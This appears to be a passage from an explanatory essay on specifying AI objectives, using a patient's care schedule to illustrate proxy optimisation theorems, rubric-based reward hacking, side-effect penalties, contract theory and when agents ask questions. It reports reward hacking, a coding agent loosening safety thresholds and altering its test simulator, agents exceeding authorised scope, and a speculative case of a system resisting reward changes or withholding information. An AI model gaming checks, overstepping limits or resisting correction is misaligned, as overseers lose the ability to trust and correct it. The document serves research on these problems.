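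A system can also keep the distribution of views and report that two of the three experts advise against the combination. Stanczak and colleagues discuss this aim as pluralistic alignment, which means designing models that can represent several perspectives instead of imposing one. Reporting the split preserves information that pooling discards, and it would warn the woman's doctor that the matter is controversial. But the distribution doesn't settle which treatment to recommend. A system that recommended plan A to 60% of patients and plan B to 40% would accurately reflect the physicians' opinions while treating identical patients differently for no medical reason. Three experts are also far too few to show how the profession is divided.

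Gong and colleagues used three AI judges to grade consultations and had to combine their judgments into one verdict. Requiring all three judges to agree tended to be stricter than human experts. Counting a criterion as met if any one judge marked it as met matched the experts best, especially for GPT-5's consultations. Gong and colleagues still used majority voting for their main results, because the lenient rule risks giving credit for questions that the system never properly asked. How serious that mistake is depends on what people use the grades for.

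The remaining option is to name an adjudicator, such as the woman's general practitioner, who hears the three experts and decides. This gives up anonymity, so the theorem no longer applies, and the result is consistent if the adjudicator is. It also gives the woman someone to question and, if necessary, to blame. But the adjudicator's tolerance for risk now counts for more than anyone else's, and a different practitioner might decide otherwise. The method is also slow, and while a hospital can manage it for one difficult patient, few hospitals could pay a physician to settle every disputed criterion among 60,000.

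An adjudicator for a model that millions of people use would have much more power than a general practitioner. Stanczak and colleagues argue that people should therefore pay attention to who sets a model's objectives, and that the affected communities should help set them. Wider participation makes it less likely that one developer's preferences are treated as everyone's. It also brings in more conflicting judgments, and someone has to choose a rule for combining those too.

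## What optimisation does to the things left out

Once developers have combined the experts' judgments into one target, an AI system can optimise it. The target is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It nearly always leaves something out, and the omission can do more harm as the system gets better at optimising.

Suppose the woman's care agency pays for up to twelve hours of help at home each week, and an AI system draws up the schedule. Her carer can supervise her exercises, help with her medicines, or take her out to see friends. Her specialists asked only for the exercises and the help with medicines, so the agency scores the schedule only on those.

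### Twelve hours and three activities

Suppose the true value of a schedule is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each activity, so each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before. The proxy is the same sum without the term for outings.

| Hours of exercise, medicines, outings | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
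| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The carer starts with six unused hours. While the system fills them, the proxy and the true value rise together. After that, the system can add more exercise or more help with medicines only by cutting the outings. The proxy keeps rising and the true value falls, slowly at first. Cutting the outings from four hours to two lowers the true value by only 0.11, while cutting the last hour lowers it by 0.79. An agency that checked on the woman halfway through might reasonably conclude that the system was working well.

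*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this pattern. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that a person values. Her utility U and a constraint function C both rise with every attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so the attributes compete for a shared resource. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The proxy includes only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the system keeps changing the state until the proxy is as high as possible.

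Their first theorem covers any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the state settles at some point s\*, then every omitted attribute k has reached its minimum there:

s\*ₖ = bₖ

The system has finished optimising only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could increase the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This holds whatever optimisation method the system uses, and it is why the outings end at zero.

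An attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster, so the second theorem concerns how bad things can get. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every level u, every incomplete proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if bₖ < B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

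"Compact" here means, roughly, that a change pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds, for example, when utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, each further unit costs at least some fixed positive amount, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

The square root of the hours cannot fall below zero, so the schedule illustrates only the first theorem. For the second, suppose each activity is worth the natural logarithm of its hours, which falls without limit as the hours approach zero. The schedule's value then starts at 1.39 and peaks at 4.16. It drops to 1.26, less than at the start, when six minutes of outings are left, and to −1.02 when 36 seconds are left. The square root probably fits outings better, because a week without one is sad but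 bearable. The logarithm is a better fit for something she cannot do without, such as drinking water.

### How general the loss is

The second theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough, and in a given case it may not be. With square roots, the schedule ends at 4.90, which is worse than the best schedule but better than the 4.00 it started from. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a similar example in which optimising an incomplete proxy raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. As Neth points out, the lower bound limits the loss because the omitted attribute cannot fall any further.

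Neth also objects that compactness rules out too much. It fails for any utility function with a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can get. But an incomplete proxy can obviously do damage in a world with a floor. He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start.

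Fully optimising the proxy misses the best outcome if Minimal Balance holds, and ends up worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. The schedule that starts at (1, 1, 4) satisfies only Minimal Balance. If the carer had started at (3, 3, 4), worth 5.46, both conditions would hold, because no schedule without outings is worth more than 4.90. Leaving something out of the proxy is therefore more dangerous when the starting point is already fairly good.

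The experts also need to agree on less under these conditions. Minimal Balance requires agreement only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance only on an order of outcomes, which may have gaps. Neither requires a common scale for pain and bleeding. Like the original theorems, however, they cover only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so someone who stops the system early may never see the loss.

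### Objectives that leave nothing out

The agency could add outings to the score, but it would still have to choose a weight for them. If outings count half as much as they should, the best schedule by the new score has 80 minutes of outings and a true value of 5.77, close to the maximum of 6. If they count a tenth as much as they should, the outings shrink to under four minutes and the true value is 5.13. In this example, a moderately wrong weight does much less harm than leaving outings out, but a very small weight does almost as much harm as leaving them out.

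The shape of the score can matter more than its weights. Suppose the agency adds up points, with one point per hour of exercise and 0.9 per hour of anything else. This score includes all three activities and weights them almost equally. But it has no diminishing returns, so the highest-scoring schedule is twelve hours of exercise. That schedule's true value is 3.46, less than at the start.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They consider proxies that include every attribute people care about and rise with each of them, but may trade them off differently than people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible states is bounded, each such state, including the one people like least, has a proxy that leads to it. In the care agency's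 case, the worst such schedules give all twelve hours to a single activity.

They also study proxies that match people's values almost everywhere. One example is a railway junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. People give the settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A system that gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a value of 1 will cause the crash, although it is right about 75% of the settings. In a continuous world, this can happen however high the required agreement is. If a proxy matches people's values perfectly except for a very thin spike in value at the worst state, a powerful enough optimiser will find the spike.

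This second result shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct is "not particularly natural" and that they have not estimated how likely training is to produce one like it. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their caveat is less reassuring about proxies that make the wrong trade-offs, because adding up points is one of the most natural ways to build a proxy.

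A target can also go wrong by rewarding the means along with the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a model with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and a system may spend a long time there before it can move on. The next state has a reward of −1 but leads to the goal, which has a large reward. From the goal, the system returns to the common state.

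With a reward of 100 at the goal and an average wait of 100 steps in the common state, a system that keeps moving earns about 0.97 per step. If the designer also gives the middle state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, a system that stays there forever earns 5 per step, whereas one that keeps moving earns about 1.03. The system will therefore stay, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible. Similarly, a clinic that gives a few points for every blood test could end up with a patient who has many tests and no treatment.

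According to Marklund and colleagues, this mistake is dangerous when the system cannot reach the goal often and can easily remain in or return to the state that is only a means. The theorem covers only the three-state example. They also show how the mistake can arise unintentionally. People often choose something because of what it will lead to, but a common method of learning rewards from their choices assumes that they enjoy the thing itself. If every comparison is between single steps from the same state, the method learns each state's expected future benefit instead of its reward.

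### How much a safe objective would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how detailed an objective would have to be to avoid these problems. It considers a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and a system that knows its environment and finds the best way to pursue that objective. In its example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator that is supposed to test its code. A designer can forbid each trick after discovering it, but cannot list them all in advance.

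Let r\* be what people really want and r̂ the objective they give the system. The theorem puts a lower bound on the information that r̂ must contain about r\* if the system's average performance is to stay above a safety threshold V†:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, q)

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable system can bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number q is roughly the true value that results from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus a margin for variation. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. Loosely, d grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and the factor 1/p grows with the number of alternatives the system needs in case it cannot achieve that outcome.

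The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, it is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest, however, that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

They reach that scale by assuming that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. On this assumption, learning that one blackout is bad would not help a system to judge the next one. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, so that a system can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. They then argue that the bound stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That condition seems too strict for broad groups, because keeping the lights on somehow is much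 easier than bringing about one exact sequence of events. Barnett's point that language models already judge many outcomes roughly as people do also suggests that values generalise better than the theorem assumes.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging counterpart to the theorem. Even an objective with very little information can improve on random or simple behaviour if one limits how hard the system optimises. Such behaviour is safe in this model because finding the extreme outcomes takes competence. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to the original or by stopping training early. Cross and colleagues favour a related idea, the quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one. In the care agency's case, any method that happened to stop at (4, 4, 4) would be ideal, but no one could tell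 from the score that this is the place to stop.

### Models trained against rubrics

Developers who train models on rubrics have produced similar curves in practice. In this training, a second model scores each answer against the rubric, and that score is the reward. The score can rise without the answer improving, either because the judge gives credit for things that are not in the answer or because the answer meets the criteria but is worse in ways the rubric does not cover.

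*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these causes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected grew, rising from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made three types of mistake in fairly equal proportions: crediting a criterion when the answer met only part of it, treating an implied point as stated, and accepting a related point in place of the right one.

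Using a stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Graders who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while graders who saw no rubric preferred the original. The gains were mainly in completeness and in criteria about whether something is present. Factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse. A rubric that rewards an answer for mentioning things encourages longer answers with more claims, which creates more opportunities for error.

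*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal in a four-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. After training, the model's HealthBench score for coverage, which uses criteria specific to each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians wrote and the training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

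The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the training reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | About +1 |
| Recommend an unjustified, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

A paraphrase alone changes the reward by about a point, so the dangerous test and the missing recommendation have barely any noticeable effect on it. Training on this reward would encourage a model to name more things and give it almost no incentive to get the main decision right.

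The trained answers were four times as long, but length doesn't seem to explain the loss of appropriateness, because cutting them by 42% did not change it. The researchers attribute the loss to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. When they kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only for complete groups, appropriateness recovered a third of its loss. Their full method also voids a group's credit if the answer does something specified as unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0.

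That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model got its high score partly from cautious answers that failed most of the other requirements. A language model, not clinicians, also assigned the scores. The reversal did not occur in every field. Two judges who saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in writing and dialogue, but they disagreed about science.

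In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) find that scores on some parts of a rubric fall as the total score rises. They identify two causes. The model favours the aspects of quality that have the most criteria, which resembles the theoretical problem of wrong weights, and some aspects have no criteria at all, which resembles the problem of missing attributes. Their remedies are to compare answers separately on each aspect and to infer the missing aspects from overall preferences. The second remedy can work only if whoever supplied those preferences noticed the missing aspect enough for it to affect their choice.

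Other results are more favourable. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that training on medical rubrics also improved a model's performance on a test of general open-ended requests, and that having doctors check the rubrics reduced the exploitation of vague criteria. Scores on tests that relied heavily on reasoning changed little. Qualities the rubric leaves out therefore do not always get worse, and may improve if they depend on the same skills as those it rewards. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this would be like a carer who becomes faster at every task and so has more time to divide among them.

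Limiting optimisation had mixed results. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the weak medical judge, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so stopping early would have helped. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a penalty for diverging from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

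Several newer methods try to detect or prevent the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never optimises the same list twice. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also grades the answers, and the method counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This count reveals grading errors on criteria in the rubric, but cannot reveal criteria missing from it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave those defects in place.

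### Penalties for side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete proxy is safe if it values the included attributes correctly and the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the outings stay at four hours, the best schedule the system can produce is (4, 4, 4), which is also the true optimum. It reaches the optimum partly because the outings happened to start at four hours. If the carer had started with one hour of outings, the system would have stopped at (5.5, 5.5, 1), which is an improvement but not the best schedule.

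Nobody can tell a system to preserve attributes that nobody has thought of, so some researchers have tried to penalise change in general. A side-effect penalty works like a frame condition, except that breaking it is penalised rather than forbidden. The system maximises its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where the designer chooses λ.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises a system for making states of the world harder to reach:

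penalty = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, and x runs through all the states in the set S. R(s, x) measures how easily the system can get from s to x. It equals 1 if the system is already at x, shrinks as x takes longer to reach, and is 0 if x cannot be reached.

Suppose there are only three states: the woman takes naproxen, uses a gel, or has had a joint replaced. Each change of treatment takes one step, which reduces R to 0.9. With naproxen as the baseline, switching to the gel makes only naproxen slightly harder to reach, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. After the operation, she can never go back to treating her own joint with either drug, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. The system will favour the gel unless the operation offers a lot more.

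Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, compares what the system could achieve before and after an action. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty = (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the system could still pursue goal i after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains the reasoning: an action that strongly affects many auxiliary goals probably affects the true objective too. Because the formula counts gains as well as losses, it also discourages a system from acquiring more power than its task needs.

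Both methods need a baseline, and each obvious choice has a flaw:

- The starting state. The system then gets a penalty for changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. A system that manages the woman's care might try to stop her from moving in with her daughter.
- The world as it would be if the system had never acted. If the penalty counts any difference from that world, the system has a reason to cancel out the good it does. Suppose it cures an infection that would have left her unable to walk. Her walking now counts as a side effect.
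- The world as it would be if the system did nothing at this one step. This removes the reason to cancel earlier benefits, but also the reason to repair earlier damage. A system that has already stopped a medicine gets no credit for noticing the harm and starting it again.

The penalties also apply to useful irreversible changes, such as a vaccination or a good education, just as they do to harmful ones. If λ is too high the system does nothing, and if it is too low the penalty has no effect. Somebody must choose which states or auxiliary goals count, which brings back the problem of choosing a vocabulary for frame axioms. If no auxiliary goal depends on the woman's friendships, a system could cut her outings without penalty.

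The early experiments, now mainly of historical interest, showed that the penalties could prevent simple accidents. Most used small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares and the designer knows every state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends attainable utility preservation in two ways. It allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values, which are hard to estimate in a complicated world, and it adjusts λ while the system is running. The adjustment has a mathematical guarantee on how often violations occur, but a person still has to define what counts as a violation.

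Developers can also penalise particular kinds of conduct instead of change in general. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents trained on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that do not affect whether the task succeeds, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents rewarded only for results learned to complete the tasks but broke the rules. When the researchers added a penalty for each violation, nearly all runs were free of violations, and the agents were about as successful as before. On a harder benchmark that a small model rarely solved, the penalty reduced harmful actions about sixfold. Such penalties work well for rules that somebody has written and a program can check, but they do not protect against unforeseen side effects.

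### Limits nobody stated and limits that were disobeyed

Suppose an agent has to find the woman an early appointment for a blood test, and it cancels her eye exam to make room. Either nobody told it to leave her other appointments alone, or somebody did and it didn't follow the instruction. Her clinic needs to know which, because adding the instruction helps only if it was missing.

In 2026, AI developers reported several cases of agents acting outside the scope that people had authorised. Such reports are hard to learn from unless they include what the agent had been told, which may differ between parts of the specification. For example, a prompt can forbid an agent to touch other appointments even though its training never penalised it for doing so. If the agent touches them anyway, it is disobeying the prompt, but part of the cause may be an omission from the reward. *RLVP* shows how this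 can happen with agents that were rewarded only for results.

The clinic could also deny the agent permission to cancel appointments. That would prevent the mistake even if nobody had stated the limit or the agent would have disobeyed it. But somebody has to realise in advance that the permission is dangerous, and without it the agent can't cancel an appointment when the woman asks it to.

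## Completing the specification while the work is under way

The agent that cancelled the woman's eye exam could have asked the clinic first. A specification can start out incomplete if somebody can fill the gaps as they appear. People who work under contracts routinely depend on this.

### Contracts that leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract with someone hired to do a job. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, and hardly any real contract does. Even a simple agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out that the buyer does not intend to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

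Economists and lawyers give several reasons why contracts have gaps. The parties cannot think of every situation, or they decide that thinking about more of them is not worth the trouble. They leave out things a court could not verify, such as whether a carer was kind. Sometimes they leave a question open on purpose, because they will know more later or expect a court to settle it. One side may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something it wants to hide.

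Most of these explanations apply to rewards too. Developers overlook situations, run out of time and plan to revise the reward later. No known training method can teach some of what they want, just as a court can't enforce a carer's kindness. Bargaining tactics are less relevant, since developers don't negotiate with a program over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

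One way to plan is to reward the measurable part of a job less. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because paying for scores draws effort away from things nobody can measure. The woman's care agency could give no extra points for more than four hours of exercise or of help with medicines. Cutting her outings to make room for more of either would then not raise the schedule's score, even though the score still ignores outings.

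The other methods fill a gap once it has appeared. Renegotiation has the closest counterpart in AI, because developers can retrain a system and users can rewrite a prompt. Changing the terms is easier than with people, who usually want something in return. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn, in a part of their discussion they call speculative, that this may not last, because a powerful system that pursued its original reward might resist a change or withhold information to prevent one.

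As a partial counterpart to implied terms, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and treat this as a reason against doing it. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her way. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that breaking it would lose her money, her job or her good name, or make her ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A rule to protect vases would not be enough, because people sometimes think breaking one is right, for example when the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need.

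Language models have since become fairly good at predicting what people would disapprove of, as Barnett argued about their moral judgments. They still have to make this prediction unprompted and for the right community. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests an evening in a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. Counting predicted disapproval against an action is harder, because the prediction then becomes a proxy objective, which a system can learn to exploit.

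Courts decide what an unclear term requires, and a person or a panel could do the same for an AI system. Courts also punish breaches, but this is harder to apply to AI. Damages and dismissal have no effect on a program, though they can influence the company that sells it.

### The written objective as evidence

A system can also treat the objective it receives as a clue to what people want instead of as the whole truth. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other researchers developed this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design. They assume that designers choose an objective because it gives good results in the situations they have in mind. By Bayes' rule,

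P(true objective | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | true objective) × P(true objective)

where the designers' test situations determine the first factor on the right.

Suppose the system that schedules the woman's care starts with a 50% probability that outings matter, and the agency's score leaves them out. If the agency designed the score for patients whose families took them out every day, it had no reason to include outings whether or not they mattered. The omission is then no evidence, so the probability stays at 50%, and the system should protect her outings or ask about them. If the agency instead tested the score on patients who lived alone, and would have noticed the problem 90% of the time if outings mattered, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The system then has some reason to think that the agency left outings out deliberately.

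Assistance games apply the same idea to a continuing relationship. A person and a system both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The system learns from her instructions, choices and corrections, so it has an incentive to accept them.

Both methods need a starting list of possible objectives. If "outings matter" is not on the list, no evidence can raise its probability. The methods help when the designers know roughly what they might have left out, but that is also when they could most easily have written it down.

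### What a question is worth

Suppose the woman's doctor leaves the instruction "double the morning tablet". The woman takes several tablets in the morning, but her notes narrow it down to two. The system estimates a 70% chance that the doctor means the diuretic and a 30% chance that it's the diabetes tablet. Doubling the right one earns 10 points. Doubling the wrong one loses 40, because it could make her faint.

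Acting on the likelier reading is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the system should not act on its best guess even though the guess is probably right. If a phone call to the doctor subtracts 2 points and settles the matter, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

Suppose acting on the correct reading of an instruction earns 10 points, acting on the wrong one loses 40, and asking first earns 8. If the likelier reading has probability p, acting on it is worth 50p − 40 points on average, so the system should ask unless it is at least 96% sure. If a mistake lost only 5 points, it could act at about 87%. The threshold depends on the stakes as well as on how unclear the instruction is, so a system that asks at a fixed level of doubt will ask too often about trivial matters and too rarely about dangerous ones.

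The system could instead tell the doctor that it will double the diuretic unless she objects. If she always reads the notice in time and objects when it is wrong, this option is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Researchers have used the same reasoning to show that a system unsure of its objective has a reason to let people switch it off. A system that is certain of its interpretation has no such reason, even if it is wrong.

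The answer also has to arrive in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a simple bound on the value of a piece of information at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is what the information would have been worth at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on it. The bound assumes that nobody can undo those actions. If half of the system's actions so far depended on its guess about the information, the information is now worth at most half as much as it was at the start.

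### Whether models ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in office work, code repair and the use of online tools. The agents could question a simulated user who knew what was missing. On the online-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete ones without asking and 78% when it could ask. The rise from 47% to 78% is better evidence than the fall from 100%, which is partly a product of the method, because the researchers kept only tasks their reference models could solve and chose half of the incomplete versions because agents had always failed them.

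Models differed in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on these tasks and in 81% on code repair, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% and 0%. Models also asked less when the user seemed busy. In 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It kept about two thirds of the benefit of asking with fewer than half as many questions.

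Gulati and colleagues used 84 of these incomplete tasks to test timing. They stopped the agents from asking and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the work. On the online-tool tasks, the share solved in at least one of three attempts was:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which file to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
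| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns its goal late has usually built the wrong thing already, but it can often find a missing file on its own. In code repair, a missing constraint was still worth supplying after 90% of the work was done (68%, against 56% without it). The claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none is therefore too strong. Some of the groups were also very small.

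When three models could choose whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, too late for most missing goals. Every task in the study had something missing, so asking in half of the sessions is not obviously too much, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker.

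Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs. They graded separately whether an agent completed the task and whether it kept to the rules, such as which data it could open. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The last column estimates how often agents would have succeeded if each question had brought them the full instructions:

| What was missing | Completed the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
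|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent gets stuck without a goal and may ask, but it can finish the job without knowing the constraints, so nothing prompts a question. The zero in the last row shows how little the agents' questions would help with frame conditions that nobody has stated. It does not show disobedience, because nobody had told the agents the rules.

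Agents rarely asked questions overall. Across all the incomplete versions, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and in 26.6% with the fourth. The choice of harness therefore affected how often agents asked, and developers can change the harness without retraining the model.

Agents seem to ask more useful questions when a detail is plainly missing than when it is vague. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong guesses, while deleting the detail could let them notice that something was missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would raise success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by less than 7 when it was ambiguous. The calculation with the two tablets is limited in the same way. It supports asking a question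 only because the system gave the second reading a probability of 30%, and a system that never thinks of that reading will double the diuretic without asking.

### Rulings and precedents

An answer settles one case, but the same question may come up again. Courts deal with this by following precedent. A judge who applies an unclear rule gives reasons, and later judges decide similar cases the same way unless they find a relevant difference. The rule gradually becomes more precise where people have disagreed about it. Nobody has to work through the million combinations of twenty features in advance, because most never come to court.

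A clinic could keep a similar record for its AI system. Suppose the clinic's rule is "at most ten doses a day" and a patient needs a skin patch that lasts a week. The pharmacist might rule that the patch counts as one dose on the day the patient puts it on, because the rule is meant to limit the work of taking medicines. The system would receive this ruling along with the rule. Because the ruling includes a reason, it would also help the system decide how to count a monthly injection.

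Precedents could also help different judges reach more consistent rulings. When Zhang and colleagues had models judge compliance with OpenAI's specification, two of the models disagreed about a science curriculum without evolution. A recorded ruling on a similar earlier request would have given both the same starting point.

Someone still has to judge which earlier case is most similar in relevant ways. Courts also act only when someone brings a dispute, usually after the harm has happened. A system may apply a bad ruling to thousands of patients before anyone objects. The clinic would need someone with the power to overturn such rulings, as higher courts can overrule lower ones.

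Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes a more general process of this kind, based on Zave and Jackson's relation between specification, assumptions and requirements. Just before the agent acts, the system builds the agent's specification by combining the user's request with company policies, manuals and records. The agent then checks the result of its action, for example by waiting for a confirmation email instead of assuming that a booking request succeeded. It saves the verified result for the next round, and a person confirms matters of preference, such as the final itinerary. Park claims that repeating this loop brings the system ever closer to the requirement, but supports the claim with two imagined applications, not tests. The claim also assumes that the checks detect the important failures and that the requirement does not change in the meantime.

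### Spizzirri's specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of values can keep a highly capable, autonomous AI system aligned, however good the statement is at the start. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. His argument has three premises.

The first is the is-ought gap, David Hume's observation that facts alone do not imply what anyone ought to do. Developers infer values from records of people's choices. But someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction, following the crowd or misreading the question, and the record looks the same in each case. More records of the same kind do not show which choices were right.

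This premise matters less for the woman's plan than for a system that has to decide what is right in general. Her doctor needs to know what she wants, which is a fact about her, and can ask about her reasons as well as her choices. The gap reappears if someone asks whether she ought to want it. Updating a system more often doesn't close the gap either, because new conversations only add more facts. Spizzirri concedes that nothing closes it and argues only that continued contact with people keeps errors from becoming permanent.

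The second premise is Berlin's value pluralism, from which Spizzirri concludes that no single utility function can represent human values completely. A system that keeps several objectives separate must still weigh them against each other when it acts. He also objects to assistance games because they assume that a person has a utility function, even though the system is unsure which one. Even if pluralism is true, a system that keeps revising its values must also choose each time it acts. Spizzirri accepts this but says that its choices would at least depend on the context and stay open to revision.

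Spizzirri's third premise, which he calls the extended frame problem, is that a system changes the world it works in, so the concepts in its specification no longer fit that world. Suppose developers train an assistant to obtain consent, meaning explicit approval. Users come to trust the assistant and then approve things they would have refused from a stranger. He argues that consent has split into two concepts, and that the original specification gives no way to distinguish them because the distinction did not exist when people wrote it.

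But people knew about manipulated consent long before AI, and courts have for centuries set aside gifts and contracts obtained by abusing another person's trust. The example shows that "explicit approval" was a poor definition of consent, and a better specification could have included what courts already recognised. Some concepts will probably change in ways nobody can foresee, as open texture suggests. The example does not show how often or how quickly this happens, which are empirical questions.

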